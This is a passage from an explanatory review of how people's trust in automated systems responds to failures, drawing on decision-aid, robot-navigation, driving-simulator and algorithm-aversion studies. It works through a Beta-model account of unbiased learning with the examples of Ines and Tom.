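Even as trust declined, people with the improving aid gave more correct answers. Rittenberg and colleagues hadn't directly measured how often people followed the aid. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) therefore had participants answer before and after seeing the aid's recommendation. They calculated how often people switched to the aid's answer when it disagreed with theirs. Reliability changed by 10 percentage points every 50 trials, and again no one received feedback.

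Among the 80 people in the analysis, trust didn't change significantly in either group, and the groups didn't differ. Reliance rose slightly with the improving aid and fell slightly with the worsening one. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was. Final accuracy followed the aid's reliability much more clearly, but this is weaker evidence about reliance than it seems, because someone who follows the same fraction of the aid's recommendations throughout will also get more answers right as the recommendations improve.

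People followed a better aid more often without trusting it more or knowing when it was right, possibly because they are wrong in a larger share of their disagreements with a better aid. When the aid is perfect, the person is wrong in every disagreement, and people are often less sure of their wrong answers than of their correct ones. They might therefore switch to the aid's answer more often even if their opinion of the aid stays the same.

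Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, told 80 participants the correct answer after every trial, which should have helped people notice the improvement if a lack of feedback had been the obstacle. The researchers expected trust to follow the aid's reliability, but it stayed flat in both groups and was higher throughout in the group whose aid had started out perfect.

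The aid that began badly remained less trusted, even though both groups' aids were right on about 225 trials and wrong on about 75, in the opposite order. By the end, the improving aid was always right and the other was right only about half the time, so both a recency effect and ordinary good sense should have led people to trust the improving aid more.

The result suggests that early experience matters, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Participants first rated their trust after ten trials, so we can't tell whether the groups already differed before they used the aid. The statistical test also seems to have treated each person's scores in different blocks as independent observations, which would make a chance difference between the groups look more certain than it was. Finally, the improving aid failed on roughly half of its first 50 trials, so people's low trust in it is little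 evidence of how a single early failure would affect trust.

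## How an unbiased learner would respond to the same failures

In the memory test, a failure lowered people's trust in the aid about three times as much as a success raised it. Whether that was an overreaction depends on how much trust would have changed in an unbiased learner, who keeps an accurate estimate of the aid's reliability. In a simple statistical model, even this learner usually loses trust faster than they gain it.

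### Trust as a running count

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, describe a person's trust with two numbers. The first, a, stands for the person's good experience with a system and the second, b, for the bad. Trust is the good experience as a share of the total:

trust = a / (a + b)

Each success adds a fixed amount to a, and each failure adds a fixed amount to b. These amounts, the weights of a success and a failure, may differ from each other and from person to person. The starting values of a and b represent what the person believed beforehand. Someone who starts with a = 2 and b = 1 has a trust of 0.67, as if they had already seen two successes and one failure.

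This is called the Beta model, after the beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each reliability between 0 and 1 is. The numbers a and b set the curve's shape, and its average is a/(a + b). Jøsang and Ismail (2002) had already proposed the same arithmetic in *The Beta Reputation System* for rating people who trade online. In their version both counts start at 1, so seven good outcomes and one bad one give 8/10, or 0.8.

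When both weights equal 1, the model describes an unbiased learner. *An analysis of the exponential decay principle in probabilistic trust models* (ElSalamouny, Krukow and Sassone, 2009) explains that if a system has a fixed but unknown chance of success, and the learner's initial beliefs follow a beta distribution, the rules of probability require the learner to add one to the success count after each success and one to the failure count after each failure.

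### Why a failure should cost more than a success earns

Let m be the learner's current trust. With equal weights of 1, the next success raises trust by

(a + 1)/(a + b + 1) − a/(a + b) = (1 − m)/(a + b + 1)

and the next failure lowers it by

a/(a + b) − a/(a + b + 1) = m/(a + b + 1)

The failure therefore moves trust m/(1 − m) times as far as the success. That is 4 times as far when trust is 0.8 and 9 times when it is 0.9. At 0.5 the two steps are equal, and below 0.5 a success moves trust further than a failure.

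Failures change trust more than successes do because people learn more from what they didn't expect. Someone who thinks a program is 90% reliable expects it to work, so they learn little from another success. A failure lowers their trust nine times as much as a success raises it, but they also expect nine successes for every failure, so the expected gains and losses cancel out. If the expected gains were larger, the learner could predict that their trust would rise, and should already have raised it.

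The same ratio, m/(1 − m), gives the number of successes an unbiased learner needs to return trust to its level before a failure. That is four successes if trust was 0.8 and nine if it was 0.9. Someone can therefore lose more trust from a failure than they gain from a success, and recover slowly, without being biased.

### The measured steps compared with the model

An unbiased learner would show a ratio of 3 at a trust of 75 out of 100. The three groups in the memory test finished with average trust between about 57 and 82, so the overall ratio is close to the model's prediction.

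The model fits less well when the groups are taken separately. At those final levels of trust, a failure should have moved trust 1.3 times as far as a success in the 70% group, 2.8 times as far in the 80% group and 4.4 times as far in the 90% group. These ratios differ mainly because a success should have raised trust more than twice as much in the 70% group as in the 90% group. But Yang and colleagues found no significant difference of this kind. The groups' trust levels were probably closer earlier in the run, which would have made the predicted differences smaller, but one might still have expected some sign of them.

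A simple count also cannot explain why a wrong recommendation reduced trust more when it led to a wrong final answer, because the aid's reliability is the same whether or not the person acts on its advice. People's ratings evidently reflected more than an estimate of reliability, and a rating of 80 may not mean that the person expects the aid to be right 80% of the time. The comparison with an unbiased learner depends on reading the scale that way. The model does show that a ratio of about 3 is not, by itself, evidence of bias.

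### Ines and Tom as unbiased learners

Suppose Ines and Tom both start with a = 2 and b = 1 and give every success and failure a weight of 1. As before, each has one failure in twenty batches, Ines on the second and Tom on the nineteenth. All the figures here are calculated from the model, not measured in an experiment.

Ines's trust rises from 0.67 to 0.75 after her first good batch, then drops to 0.60 when the second one fails. Tom's trust has climbed to 0.952 by the time one of his batches fails, and the failure lowers it only to 0.909. Both finish at 21/23, or 0.913, because the order of the results doesn't affect the totals.

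The early failure causes a drop more than three times as large as the late one, even though Tom has more trust to lose by the time of the late failure. By batch 19, he has so much experience with the program that one more result can't change his estimate much. Guo and Yang suggest that real users may respond the same way, losing substantial trust after a first failure but not after a later one. The shrinking steps that Yu and colleagues found in their glass-inspection experiment also fit this account.

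Tom's trust falls by less than Ines's but takes much longer to recover. He would need twenty good batches to get back to 0.952, whereas she needs only three to get back to 0.75. Tom had seen more successes per failure, so he needs more new successes to restore that proportion.

Experience also slows the rebuilding of trust. Ines's trust is 0.67 both at the start and after her third batch, but a good batch adds 0.083 the first time and only 0.048 the second. Greater experience could therefore help explain why trust rose less after the period of low reliability in the driving study *Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction*.

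Ines and Tom finish at the same level, but over the twenty batches Ines's average rating is 0.822 and Tom's is 0.901, a gap of about eight points on a 100-point scale.

### When it makes sense to forget

So far Ines and Tom have given their first batch as much weight as their latest, which is right only if the program stays the same. If an update might have made it better or worse, recent results are better evidence of how it works now. Jøsang and Ismail allow for this with a forgetting factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies all the earlier evidence each time a new result arrives. With a factor of 0.9, a failure counts as 1 when it happens, 0.9 after one more batch and 0.81 after two.

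The table compares Ines and Tom with and without this factor, which applies to the batches they have seen but not to their starting values.

| Measure | Ines | Tom | Ines, forgetting | Tom, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop at the failure | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.158 | 0.085 |
| Average of the ratings after each batch | 0.822 | 0.901 | 0.822 | 0.871 |
| Rating after batch 20 | 0.913 | 0.913 | 0.902 | 0.839 |

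With forgetting, Tom's final rating is six points below Ines's because his failure is more recent, but his average is still five points above hers. Someone comparing the two users could conclude from their averages that early failures are worse, from their final ratings with forgetting that late failures are worse, and from their final ratings without forgetting that timing makes no difference. All three results can occur without any bias in how the users treat failures.

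Forgetting also makes every failure lower the estimate more. In an example from ElSalamouny and colleagues, a learner starts from a = 1 and b = 1, then sees five successes and a failure. Without forgetting, the failure lowers the estimate from 0.86 to 0.75. With a forgetting factor of 0.5, it lowers the estimate from 0.75 to just under its starting value of 0.5. ElSalamouny and colleagues also show that forgetting limits how confident a learner can become. With a factor of 0.9, the evidence never adds up to more than ten batches' worth, so a failure can still cause a noticeable drop after years of use.

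ElSalamouny and colleagues call forgetting the wrong approach when a system's reliability is fixed, but a potentially useful one when the system can switch between states. They cite a proposal to set the factor at 1 − 1/n, where n is roughly the number of results over which the system stays the same, so 0.9 would suit a program that changes about every ten batches. But they know of no method for estimating n, and an ordinary user could do little better than guess.

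A learner who knows that a system can break down may have good reason to lose trust even faster. ElSalamouny and colleagues represent such systems with hidden Markov models, in which a system moves between states the user can't observe directly. In an invented example, a program gets 99% of batches right when it is healthy and 5% right when it has a fault. Before each batch there is a 1% chance that a fault has set in, and faults usually last for a while. After one bad batch, the probability of a fault rises to 49%, and the learner's estimate of the chance that the next batch will be right falls from 98% to about 53%. Lee and Moray's operators may have reasoned similarly, since the fault in the pump they supervised could persist from one trial to the next.

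In this example, though, trust should return almost as quickly as it fell. After one good batch, a fault would be very unlikely and the estimate would return to about 95%. So the possibility of a breakdown can justify losing trust suddenly, but not regaining it slowly once the system is clearly working again.

### What would show bias or lasting damage

One kind of bias would be to give a failure more weight than a success. Let k be the weight of a failure divided by the weight of a success, so that k = 1 for an unbiased learner. The number of successes needed to make up for one failure is then

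k × m/(1 − m)

Manzey and colleagues estimated that it took about 20 successes to restore trust in their life-support aid after an early failure. If participants' trust before the failure was equivalent to 0.95, an unbiased learner would have needed 19, so the estimate would show no sign of bias. If it was equivalent to 0.8, an unbiased learner would have needed only 4, and k would be 5. A trust of 0.95 is plausible because participants had already practised with an aid that made no mistakes. The figure of 20 therefore can't settle whether people overreacted.

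It may be easier to detect unequal weights from the level at which trust eventually settles. For a system with a constant reliability r, Guo and Yang show that trust approaches a fixed level, which in terms of k is

r / (r + k(1 − r))

An unbiased learner's trust settles at the system's reliability, r. If failures weighed three times as much as successes, trust in a 90% reliable system would settle at only 0.75. By this test, the participants in Yu and colleagues' experiment look unbiased on average, because their trust ended up matching each aid's accuracy. In the memory test, trust ended up lower than reliability. If it had settled by the fortieth trial, the final ratings imply that k, the weight of a failure relative to a success, was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 in the three groups. These values suggest some extra weight on failures, but less than the threefold difference in steps might suggest.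 They would also be too high if people had started with low trust that was still rising at the fortieth trial.

Early impressions might also affect how people weigh later evidence. Someone who has seen a program fail might dismiss its next few successes as luck. Suppose each success after a failure counts only half as much. Ines would then finish at 0.857 and Tom at 0.911, because nearly all her successes came after the failure and only one of his did.

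Final ratings are a useful test here. Jøsang and Ismail note that the order of evidence makes no difference when nothing is forgotten, and forgetting makes a late failure lower the final rating more than an early one. So if two groups see the same number of successes and failures, but the group with the early failure gives the lower final rating, neither forgetting nor any fixed weighting of successes and failures can explain the difference. The lower trust in Holland and Neyedli's improving aid is weak evidence of this kind.

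A failure can also do lasting damage to trust even if people learn without bias, because it can lead them to stop using the system. If Ines gives up on any program she trusts less than 0.65, she stops using this one after its early failure and her estimate stays at 0.60, while Tom never comes close to giving up. *Why So Cynical?* proposes that people tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are for the same reason. They find out when they have trusted the wrong person, but not when they have declined to trust someone who would have honoured that trust.

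### How well the model predicts real ratings

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people from the drone experiment by Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues. Each person steered four simulated drones with a joystick while looking for threats in their images, helped by a detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's ratings, Guo and Yang first estimated the starting values and weights from the other 38 people's data. They then adjusted these estimates using the person's first ten ratings and every tenth rating after that.

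The Beta model's predictions had a root mean square error of 0.072, or about 7 points on a 100-point scale. The error was about 10 points for a version of Lee and Moray's equation and about 14 for another model, OPTIMo. Guo and Yang had changed both to use only the drones' record of successes and failures. They suggest that the Beta model did better partly because its changes in trust get smaller with experience, whereas the other two models update trust by a linear rule.

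However, a small error doesn't show that people reason like the model. The error rose from 6 points to 8.5 when the model received a new rating only every 25 trials instead of every two, so some of its accuracy came from asking people how much they trusted the drones. Guo and Yang also didn't compare the model with a baseline that assumes trust stays at the last rating, which would work well for anyone whose trust has levelled off.

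Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2022) tested the model on a messier task in *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task*. Their 45 participants searched 100 houses, and at each one a drone recommended either going straight in or first sending an armoured robot, which was safer but took longer. Because the best choice depended on both safety and time, the researchers counted a recommendation as a success if following it would have brought a higher reward than doing the opposite. The model's typical error rose to nearly 13 points.

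Guo and Yang limit the model to cases where the system's ability stays constant and each result is either a success or a failure that the user learns about straight away. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues repeat these limits in their review but consider the model potentially useful for other tasks where researchers can record the system's performance and people's trust.

### Steady updaters, disbelievers and oscillators

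Guo and Yang sorted their participants into the Bayesian decision makers, disbelievers and oscillators mentioned earlier, based on how well the model predicted their ratings and how much they trusted the drones overall. Bayesian decision makers had ratings that followed the model. "Steady updaters" might be a clearer name, since the model allows unequal weights and a good fit doesn't make someone unbiased. Disbelievers reported low trust throughout, while oscillators' trust swung up and down in ways the model couldn't predict. Four of the 39 participants almost always reported very low trust.

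*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (Chung and Yang, 2024) reports the share of each type among the 130 people in the surveillance experiment mentioned earlier, whose threat detector was only 62% to 70% reliable. The last three columns of the table are calculated from the average starting values and weights reported for each type.

| Type | People | Typical error | Starting trust | Weight of a failure ÷ weight of a success | Step after a failure ÷ step after a success, at the start |
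|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady updaters | 91 (70%) | 0.057 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 1.5 |
| Disbelievers | 25 (19%) | 0.064 | 0.18 | 15 | 3.2 |
| Oscillators | 14 (11%) | 0.243 | 0.52 | about 1.8 | about 1.9 |

The steady updaters gave failures slightly less weight than successes, but a failure still moved their trust 1.5 times as far as a success did, because they started out with more trust than distrust in the detector. The disbelievers gave failures 15 times the weight of successes, but their trust was so low that a failure moved it only about three times as far as a success did. Comparing only how far trust moved would make the two groups look much more alike than they were.

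The disbelievers seem to meet the criterion of unequal weights, but perhaps only because of how the model works. The detector is right about two-thirds of the time, so the model can keep predicting low trust only by giving successes almost no weight. Someone who ignored the detector and rated their trust at 10 on every trial would produce similar weights without reacting to failures.

In Guo and Yang's data, failures generally had more weight than successes. The same was true on average across Chung and Yang's 130 participants, for whom failures weighed about 1.6 times as much as successes. But the disbelievers, a fifth of the sample, account for nearly half of the total failure weight, and the 1.6 ratio describes neither them nor the steady updaters. A moderate average bias could therefore come from a minority with extreme values.

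Disbelievers followed the detector without checking the images on 18% of trials, compared with 42% for steady updaters. The extra checking lowered disbelievers' scores on the steering task they had to do at the same time, and it didn't significantly improve their scores for detecting threats.

There are reasons not to take the three types too literally. Bhat and colleagues found the same three among their participants, but all three studies share an author and sorted people by the same two features, one of which was the model's prediction error. An oscillator is therefore partly someone the model fails to predict. The driving study sorted people by other features and found two groups, which Chung and Yang describe as confident and sceptical. The confident drivers started with more trust, lost it more slowly after failures and recovered more of it.

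It's also hard to predict which type someone will be. Chung and Yang's method, which uses traits such as neuroticism and expectations of automation, classified 70% of people correctly. Guessing that everyone was a steady updater would have been about as accurate overall, but it would have missed every disbeliever and oscillator, most of whom their method identified.

Experiments on timing usually compare separate groups of people, so an uneven mix of types could look like a timing effect. In Chung and Yang's experiment, steady updaters typically gave ratings of about 57 out of 100, and disbelievers about 12. In a group of 20, replacing one steady updater with a disbeliever would lower the average by a little over 2 points. Three extra disbelievers in the early-failure group would produce a gap of nearly 7 points, almost as large as the difference in average trust between Ines and Tom.

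## A robot course and a driving simulator: early against late failures

The most direct test of the early-failure effect is to give people the same failure early, midway or late and keep everything else the same. Lee and Moray, Manzey and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues did not do this. Roboticists at the University of Massachusetts Lowell and Carnegie Mellon University ran the test twice and got opposite results. Later failures seemed to damage trust more in 2012, but early ones did in 2013. Two later driving-simulator experiments help explain the difference.

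### Steering a robot between boxes

In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (2012), Desai, Medvedev and colleagues had people steer a real robot through a slalom course. As Lewis and colleagues describe the task, boxes along the course carried directions such as "turn right". The person could read these through the robot's camera, and the robot supposedly read them from a code. The robot chose the turns itself when its autonomy was switched on, and the person chose them when the autonomy was reduced. When the robot failed, it took a wrong turn, as if it had misread the code.

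Participants also had a second task, which kept them busy enough to need the robot's autonomy. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, who reanalysed the data in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, report that a spoken message after each wrong turn gave the number of wrong turns so far and the penalty for them.

Each participant drove several runs. In some runs the robot became unreliable for a while, near the start, in the middle or near the end. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after every run, and their scores fell most when the unreliable period came in the middle or near the end.

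A recency effect would explain that result, but so would ordinary recovery. If trust takes time to return, people whose robot had just failed would have trusted it less when they filled in the questionnaire, even if they remembered its performance accurately.

Participants who finished a run badly may also have marked the robot down partly out of frustration with themselves. Desai and colleagues found that participants' trust depended more on their own actions than on how well the robot performed, and that the bad spells changed how they rated their own driving.

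The early failures were also early only within their run. Because the order of the runs varied, many participants must have seen the robot fail before they started the run with early failures. So the experiment is a better test of the effect of failure timing within a short run than of first impressions.

### Asking during the run

In the follow-up, *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues asked people about their trust during the run as well as after it. From time to time, participants pressed a button to show whether their trust had gone up or down. The running total of these changes forms a trust curve, and the area under it gives a single score for the run.

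In the lecture slides *Designing Robots for Humans*, Yanco, one of the researchers, lists 12 participants in the basic experiment and another 16 in a version where the robot also indicated how confident it was. Wrong turns reduced the participants' pay, which also depended on their speed, collisions and performance on the second task.

This time early failures lowered the trust score more than later ones, but the questionnaire after the run did not show that loss. The same people provided both measures, so differences between the 2012 and 2013 participants can't explain the disagreement. Desai and colleagues also found that trust had inertia, as Lee and Moray had in their simulated plant.

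The robot's confidence display was another case in which people's reliance on a system changed but their reported trust did not. In Yanco's summary, people who saw the display chose better between the two modes, but they also switched more often and had a heavier workload.

### Why a total over the run makes early failures look worse

Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek argue in *How Can I Trust You?* (2025) that the 2013 method alone could have produced the early-failure effect. A score that adds up trust over the whole run includes the entire recovery after an early failure. After a late failure, the run ends before most of the recovery, so the score leaves out most of the period of low trust.

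As a hypothetical example of how large this effect can be, suppose people rate their trust 12 times during a run. Each failure lowers trust by 10 points, and trust then recovers by one point per rating.

| Failure just before | Immediate drop | Total points missing over the run | Points still missing at the last rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 2 | 10 | 55 | 0 |
| Rating 7 | 10 | 45 | 5 |
| Rating 11 | 10 | 19 | 9 |

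The failure and the recovery are the same in every row. The early failure is nearly three times as bad as the late one when judged by the total, but the late failure is by far the worst when judged by the last rating. An unbiased learner who gradually forgets old results can produce the same disagreement between the two measures.

The example resembles the robot course results, where early failures looked worst in the total and middle and late ones looked worst in the questionnaire at the end. But it can explain those results only if trust recovers slowly. If trust came back within three or four ratings, early and middle failures would have the same total, whereas Yanco reports that early failures differed from middle ones too. The inertia found in the 2013 experiment makes slow recovery plausible. However, Ebinger and colleagues didn't reanalyse the robot data, so they have shown only how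 the result could have arisen without an early-failure effect.

Button presses also don't record how much trust changed. A person who loses most of their trust after a wrong turn presses "down" once, then presses "up" once after regaining a little, so the two changes appear to cancel out. The presses therefore can't show whether an early failure reduced trust more than a late one, which is what the early-failure effect is usually taken to mean.

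The total is still a useful measure of how long people stay wary, which matters if they check or switch off a system whenever their trust is low.

### When people took control from the robot

Kaniarasu and colleagues counted how often participants in the 2012 experiment switched between modes, in either direction, and how many of those switches followed a warning about a wrong turn.

| When the robot was unreliable | All switches | Switches prompted by a warning |
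|---|---|---|
| Early | 125 | 11 (8.8%) |
| Middle | 181 | 17 (9.4%) |
| Late | 94 | 11 (11.7%) |

People switched most when the robot failed in the middle of the run, and about 90% of all switches were unrelated to a warning. They may have expected a mistake, wanted to handle a difficult stretch themselves, or decided to give the robot another chance.

The total number of switches is a poor measure of distrust because someone who takes over for good after a wrong turn switches only once, while someone who takes over and later hands control back switches twice. A late failure also leaves little time to hand control back, which may partly explain why the late runs had the fewest switches, but it can't explain why the early runs had fewer than the middle ones.

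Reaction times are also hard to interpret. In the reanalysis, people took longest to switch after a warning when the robot had failed early, and they let more warnings pass before switching. Kaniarasu and colleagues conclude that people were slower to recognise an early drop in reliability. Yet they also cite the original analysis, in which people took twice as long to switch away from autonomy when the failures came in the middle as when they came early. The reanalysis covers at most 39 switches, all prompted by warnings, so its results could easily differ from those for the full set.

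Among the people who did switch after a warning, those who had let more warnings pass trusted the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spent more of the run with its autonomy on (0.42). The researchers suggest that people faced with repeated failures couldn't tell the robot's mistakes from their own and settled for the easier way of driving. Heavy reliance could also have caused the low trust, because the longer someone leaves the robot in charge, the more wrong turns they see it make.

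### Two swerves in a fifteen-minute drive

Ebinger and colleagues designed their own experiment to avoid the problem with totals. They recruited 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving and put them in a simulated car that could drive itself on a motorway. Drivers of such a car may look away from the road, but they must take over if the car signals them to or if they notice a serious malfunction. The participants could watch YouTube videos on a tablet during the drive, and nobody had told them what errors the car might make.

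The drive that tested timing lasted about 15 minutes and covered 33 kilometres. The car twice swerved strongly into the neighbouring lane for about 20 seconds. For half the drivers this happened after 4.3 and 9.4 kilometres, and for the other half after 21.6 and 26.7 kilometres. An experimenter asked drivers eight times over an intercom to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7. Some of these questions came 10 and 90 seconds after a swerve, so the researchers could compare trust after early and late failures at the same delays. Eye-tracking glasses recorded whether the driver was watching the road or the video.

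Trust fell as soon as the car swerved. It was rising again ten seconds after the second swerve ended, and it continued to rise until the sixth of the eight ratings. Ebinger and colleagues describe the recovery as full because trust returned to its starting level. They could trace it only in the 20 drivers whose failures came early, who drove for about ten more minutes after the second swerve, compared with less than three for the late group.

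"Full" here means a return to the initial level of trust. The experiment had no group whose car never swerved, so it can't show how much people would have trusted the car after a trouble-free drive. The life-support experiment did have a comparable group, and its trust stayed above that of people who had seen an early failure.

Drivers also started watching the road more when the car swerved and went back to their videos just as quickly once it was driving normally. In Manzey and colleagues' study, by contrast, checking stayed high after trust had begun to recover. One possible reason is that drivers gave up something they enjoyed to watch the road, whereas checking was the main job of the people supervising the life-support aid.

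However, the contrast between trust and monitoring may be partly an artefact. The researchers measured monitoring in one-minute blocks that didn't line up exactly with the swerves, and they had usable eye-tracking data from only 19 drivers in the early group. They could have missed a small, slow final stage in the return to normal monitoring. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether trust and behaviour recovered at different speeds.

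### How much the null result rules out

Ebinger and colleagues calculated drivers' loss of trust as a percentage of their rating just before the failure. The average loss was 30.9% after an early failure and 34.6% after a late one. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers conclude that timing did not influence the impact of the failure.

They measured the loss of trust as a percentage because trust tends to build up over a drive, which gives people more to lose later on. That is reasonable, but it affects the result. If one driver's trust falls from 4 to 3 and another's from 6 to 4.5, both lose 25%, although the second loses half a point more. Late failures might therefore have looked somewhat worse in raw points.

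The two averages are close, but individual drivers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 27 percentage points in the early group and 21 in the late group. With 20 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference (early loss minus late loss) runs from about −19 to +12 percentage points. The data are therefore compatible with an early failure causing a loss 12 points larger than a late one, a substantial effect when the average loss is about 33%. They are equally compatible with a late failure causing a loss 19 points larger. On these figures, the true difference would have had to be about 22 points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

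The interval does rule out very large effects. When Ines and Tom were unbiased learners who forgot nothing, she lost 20% of her trust after her early failure and he lost 4.5% of his after his late one. That gap of more than 15 points lies outside the interval. If the drivers had learned the same way from a similar starting point, the early group should have lost noticeably more trust than the late group.

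But the early group wasn't at a similar starting point, because everyone had already completed two 15-minute drives. The first took place in sunshine with a highly reliable car. In the second, there was heavy rain, half of the driver's payment supposedly depended on good driving, and the car drifted slightly towards the lane marking four times. Drivers responded strongly to these conditions:

| Measure | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
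|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 7) | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took over | 1.3 | 3.3 |
| Share of time spent looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

By the time of the "early" failure, drivers had spent half an hour with automated driving and had watched the car wander within its lane. The researchers told them that each drive used a different version of the system so that they would treat the third drive as a fresh start. Even a driver who believed this would have known that such a car can drift. The experiment shows that a failure a few minutes into the third drive did roughly as much damage as one about eight minutes later, but it is much weaker evidence about a failure in someone's first few minutes with an automated car.

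Ebinger and colleagues had expected the early failure to reduce trust more, on the theory that drivers gradually learn how a system works and that people lose less trust when they can explain what went wrong. But drivers could learn little from this drive. The car swerved in good conditions for no visible reason, so eight more minutes of experience probably didn't help them explain it.

### A zigzag in the first minute

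An earlier simulator experiment comes closer to testing first impressions. In *Why Does the Automation Say One Thing but Does Something Else?* (2022), Manchon, Beaufort and colleagues gave 61 people a 35-minute automated drive after only five minutes of training. The lane markings disappeared one minute into the drive for half of them and near the end for the other half. The car then zigzagged by up to 1.2 metres until it detected the markings again 350 metres later.

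In between, the car dealt correctly with roadworks, a slow truck and a deer crossing the road. Both groups finished with an unexpected request to take over. The researchers also varied how accurate the coloured lights were that showed whether the car had detected a problem. For some drivers the lights were always right, and for others they gave four false alarms and missed two real events. Drivers rated their trust from 0 to 100 at ten points during the drive.

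Drivers who had the early zigzag trusted the car more at the next rating, six minutes later, but their trust then levelled off even though the car handled everything well. The late group's trust kept rising until the zigzag. Manchon and colleagues take this as evidence that a bad start has a lasting effect. With reliable lights, the late group's ratings were 7.65 points higher than the early group's across the drive, after allowing for differences such as how much people had trusted automated driving beforehand. With unreliable lights, the two groups' ratings did not clearly differ.

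For most of the drive, however, this comparison is between people who had seen the car fail and people who had not yet seen it fail. The late group ought to have trusted the car more during that time, even if they would have reacted to an early zigzag just as the early group did. The robot course has the same problem, except that its measure is a total and this one is an average.

The immediate drops in trust suggest the opposite. Compared with ratings during normal driving, trust was about 17 points lower just after an early zigzag and 26 points lower just after a late one. The researchers didn't test whether these drops differed from each other, and the late group probably had more trust to lose. Still, a single study's ratings can seem to support both claims about timing.

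The final questionnaire allows a fairer comparison because both groups had by then experienced the same events, though in a different order. The table gives the median score for each group, with drivers split by whether their initial trust in automated driving was above or below average.

| Trust before the drive | Lights | Final score, early zigzag | Final score, late zigzag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher | Reliable | 82 | 87 |
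| Higher | Unreliable | 83 | 82 |
| Lower | Reliable | 54 | 64 |
| Lower | Unreliable | 58 | 72 |

The late groups scored higher in three of the four comparisons, by 10 points or more among people who were initially sceptical. A recency effect should have lowered the late groups' scores, and forgetting can't explain why they were higher. The pattern suggests that a bad start may make people discount the good driving that follows.

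This evidence is weak because each score comes from only seven to nine people, and Manchon and colleagues didn't test these differences. The drivers also answered questions about automated driving in general, such as whether they would hand over the wheel in fog or when tired, and their answers may depend less on what happened a few minutes earlier. The last thing every driver experienced was the sudden request to take over, which lowered trust about as much as the zigzag did. That would have weakened any recency effect from the zigzag.

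Manchon and colleagues suggest that people's trust recovers from a malfunction if they have already seen the car drive well, and they cite another experiment in which trust returned within minutes after a failure in the middle of a drive. Their own experiment couldn't test this, because the late group's drive ended soon after the zigzag. Those drivers would have needed another half-hour on the road, as the early group had.

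## Algorithmic advice: errors at the start, in the middle and at the end

Algorithmic advice has no effect until someone follows it, whereas a self-driving car acts unless the driver stops it. Because people can accept or ignore each recommendation, researchers can see whether they still follow the algorithm after an error, as well as how they rate it. Experiments with advice provide the clearest evidence so far that an early error does more lasting damage to trust than a late one, but in several of them the late error seemed worse.

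### Avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to play business school admissions officers and predict how successful past applicants had been compared with their classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information.

Some participants first saw the model's predictions for 15 applicants next to the true results. Others made 15 predictions themselves and saw the results, while the rest did both or neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their pay for ten more applicants. They earned a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the true result.

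The model outperformed people in all five studies, which had between 206 and 1,036 participants each. But participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. In one study the human forecaster was another participant, so participants' pride in their own judgement can't fully explain the result. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake.

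Some loss of confidence would have been reasonable, since anyone who expected near-perfect predictions had learned otherwise, but people were wrong to prefer a worse forecaster. These studies didn't test timing, because the model's errors could fall anywhere among the 15 applicants. They also couldn't show whether trust recovered, because people made a single choice for all ten remaining predictions.

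Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, followed 87 people through ten decisions. Each time, participants forecast the water level of a river to decide how high to stack sandbags, saw an adviser's forecast, revised their own if they wished, and then learned the true level. The researchers told 42 of them that the adviser was an algorithm and 45 that it was a human expert, but gave both groups the same advice. The first piece of advice was bad enough that following it cost participants 30% of their starting money, and the other nine were good.

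The bad advice did not reduce the weight people gave to the algorithm significantly more than the weight they gave to the expert. Between the second forecast and the tenth, the weight of the algorithm's advice then rose by 0.28 more than the weight of the expert's. That difference is large compared with the average weight of 0.36, but it was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for people's initial expectations.

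The lack of an immediate difference is weak evidence against algorithm aversion. With so few participants, the data are compatible with the algorithm losing about 0.27 more weight than the expert, which is three-quarters of the average weight. Each forecast also came with the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, so people could see the bad forecast as one error in a longer record. Everyone received the bad advice first, so there is no late error to compare it with.

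*Dynamics of Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (Gill, Gillenkirch and colleagues, 2024) cites two other experiments in which bad advice reduced reliance on an algorithm more sharply than reliance on a human. The flood forecast result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding, but it suggests that people can come to rely on an algorithm again if they have repeated chances to use it.

### One large error, early or late

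Kim, Yang and Zhang (2023), in *When Algorithms Err*, mainly studied how the timing of an error affects reliance on an algorithm. In two laboratory experiments, people used a predictive algorithm that made a substantial error either when they had just started using it or after they had used it for an extended period. The early error caused a substantial and lasting drop in reliance, while the late error caused a smaller, temporary one.

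This result fits the early-failure effect better than any of the robot or car results do. It concerns what people did after the error, so it doesn't depend on adding up trust over a whole run.

An unbiased learner would also react more strongly to an early error, as the example of Ines and Tom showed. But in that example Tom, who saw the late error, took much longer than Ines to regain what he had lost, whereas Kim and colleagues found that the loss from a late error soon disappeared.

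This may be because people give up on an algorithm once their opinion of it falls below some level, as Ines did in one version of the example. A late error would then barely change what they do, while an early one could make them ignore the predictions and miss the evidence that the algorithm was working well.

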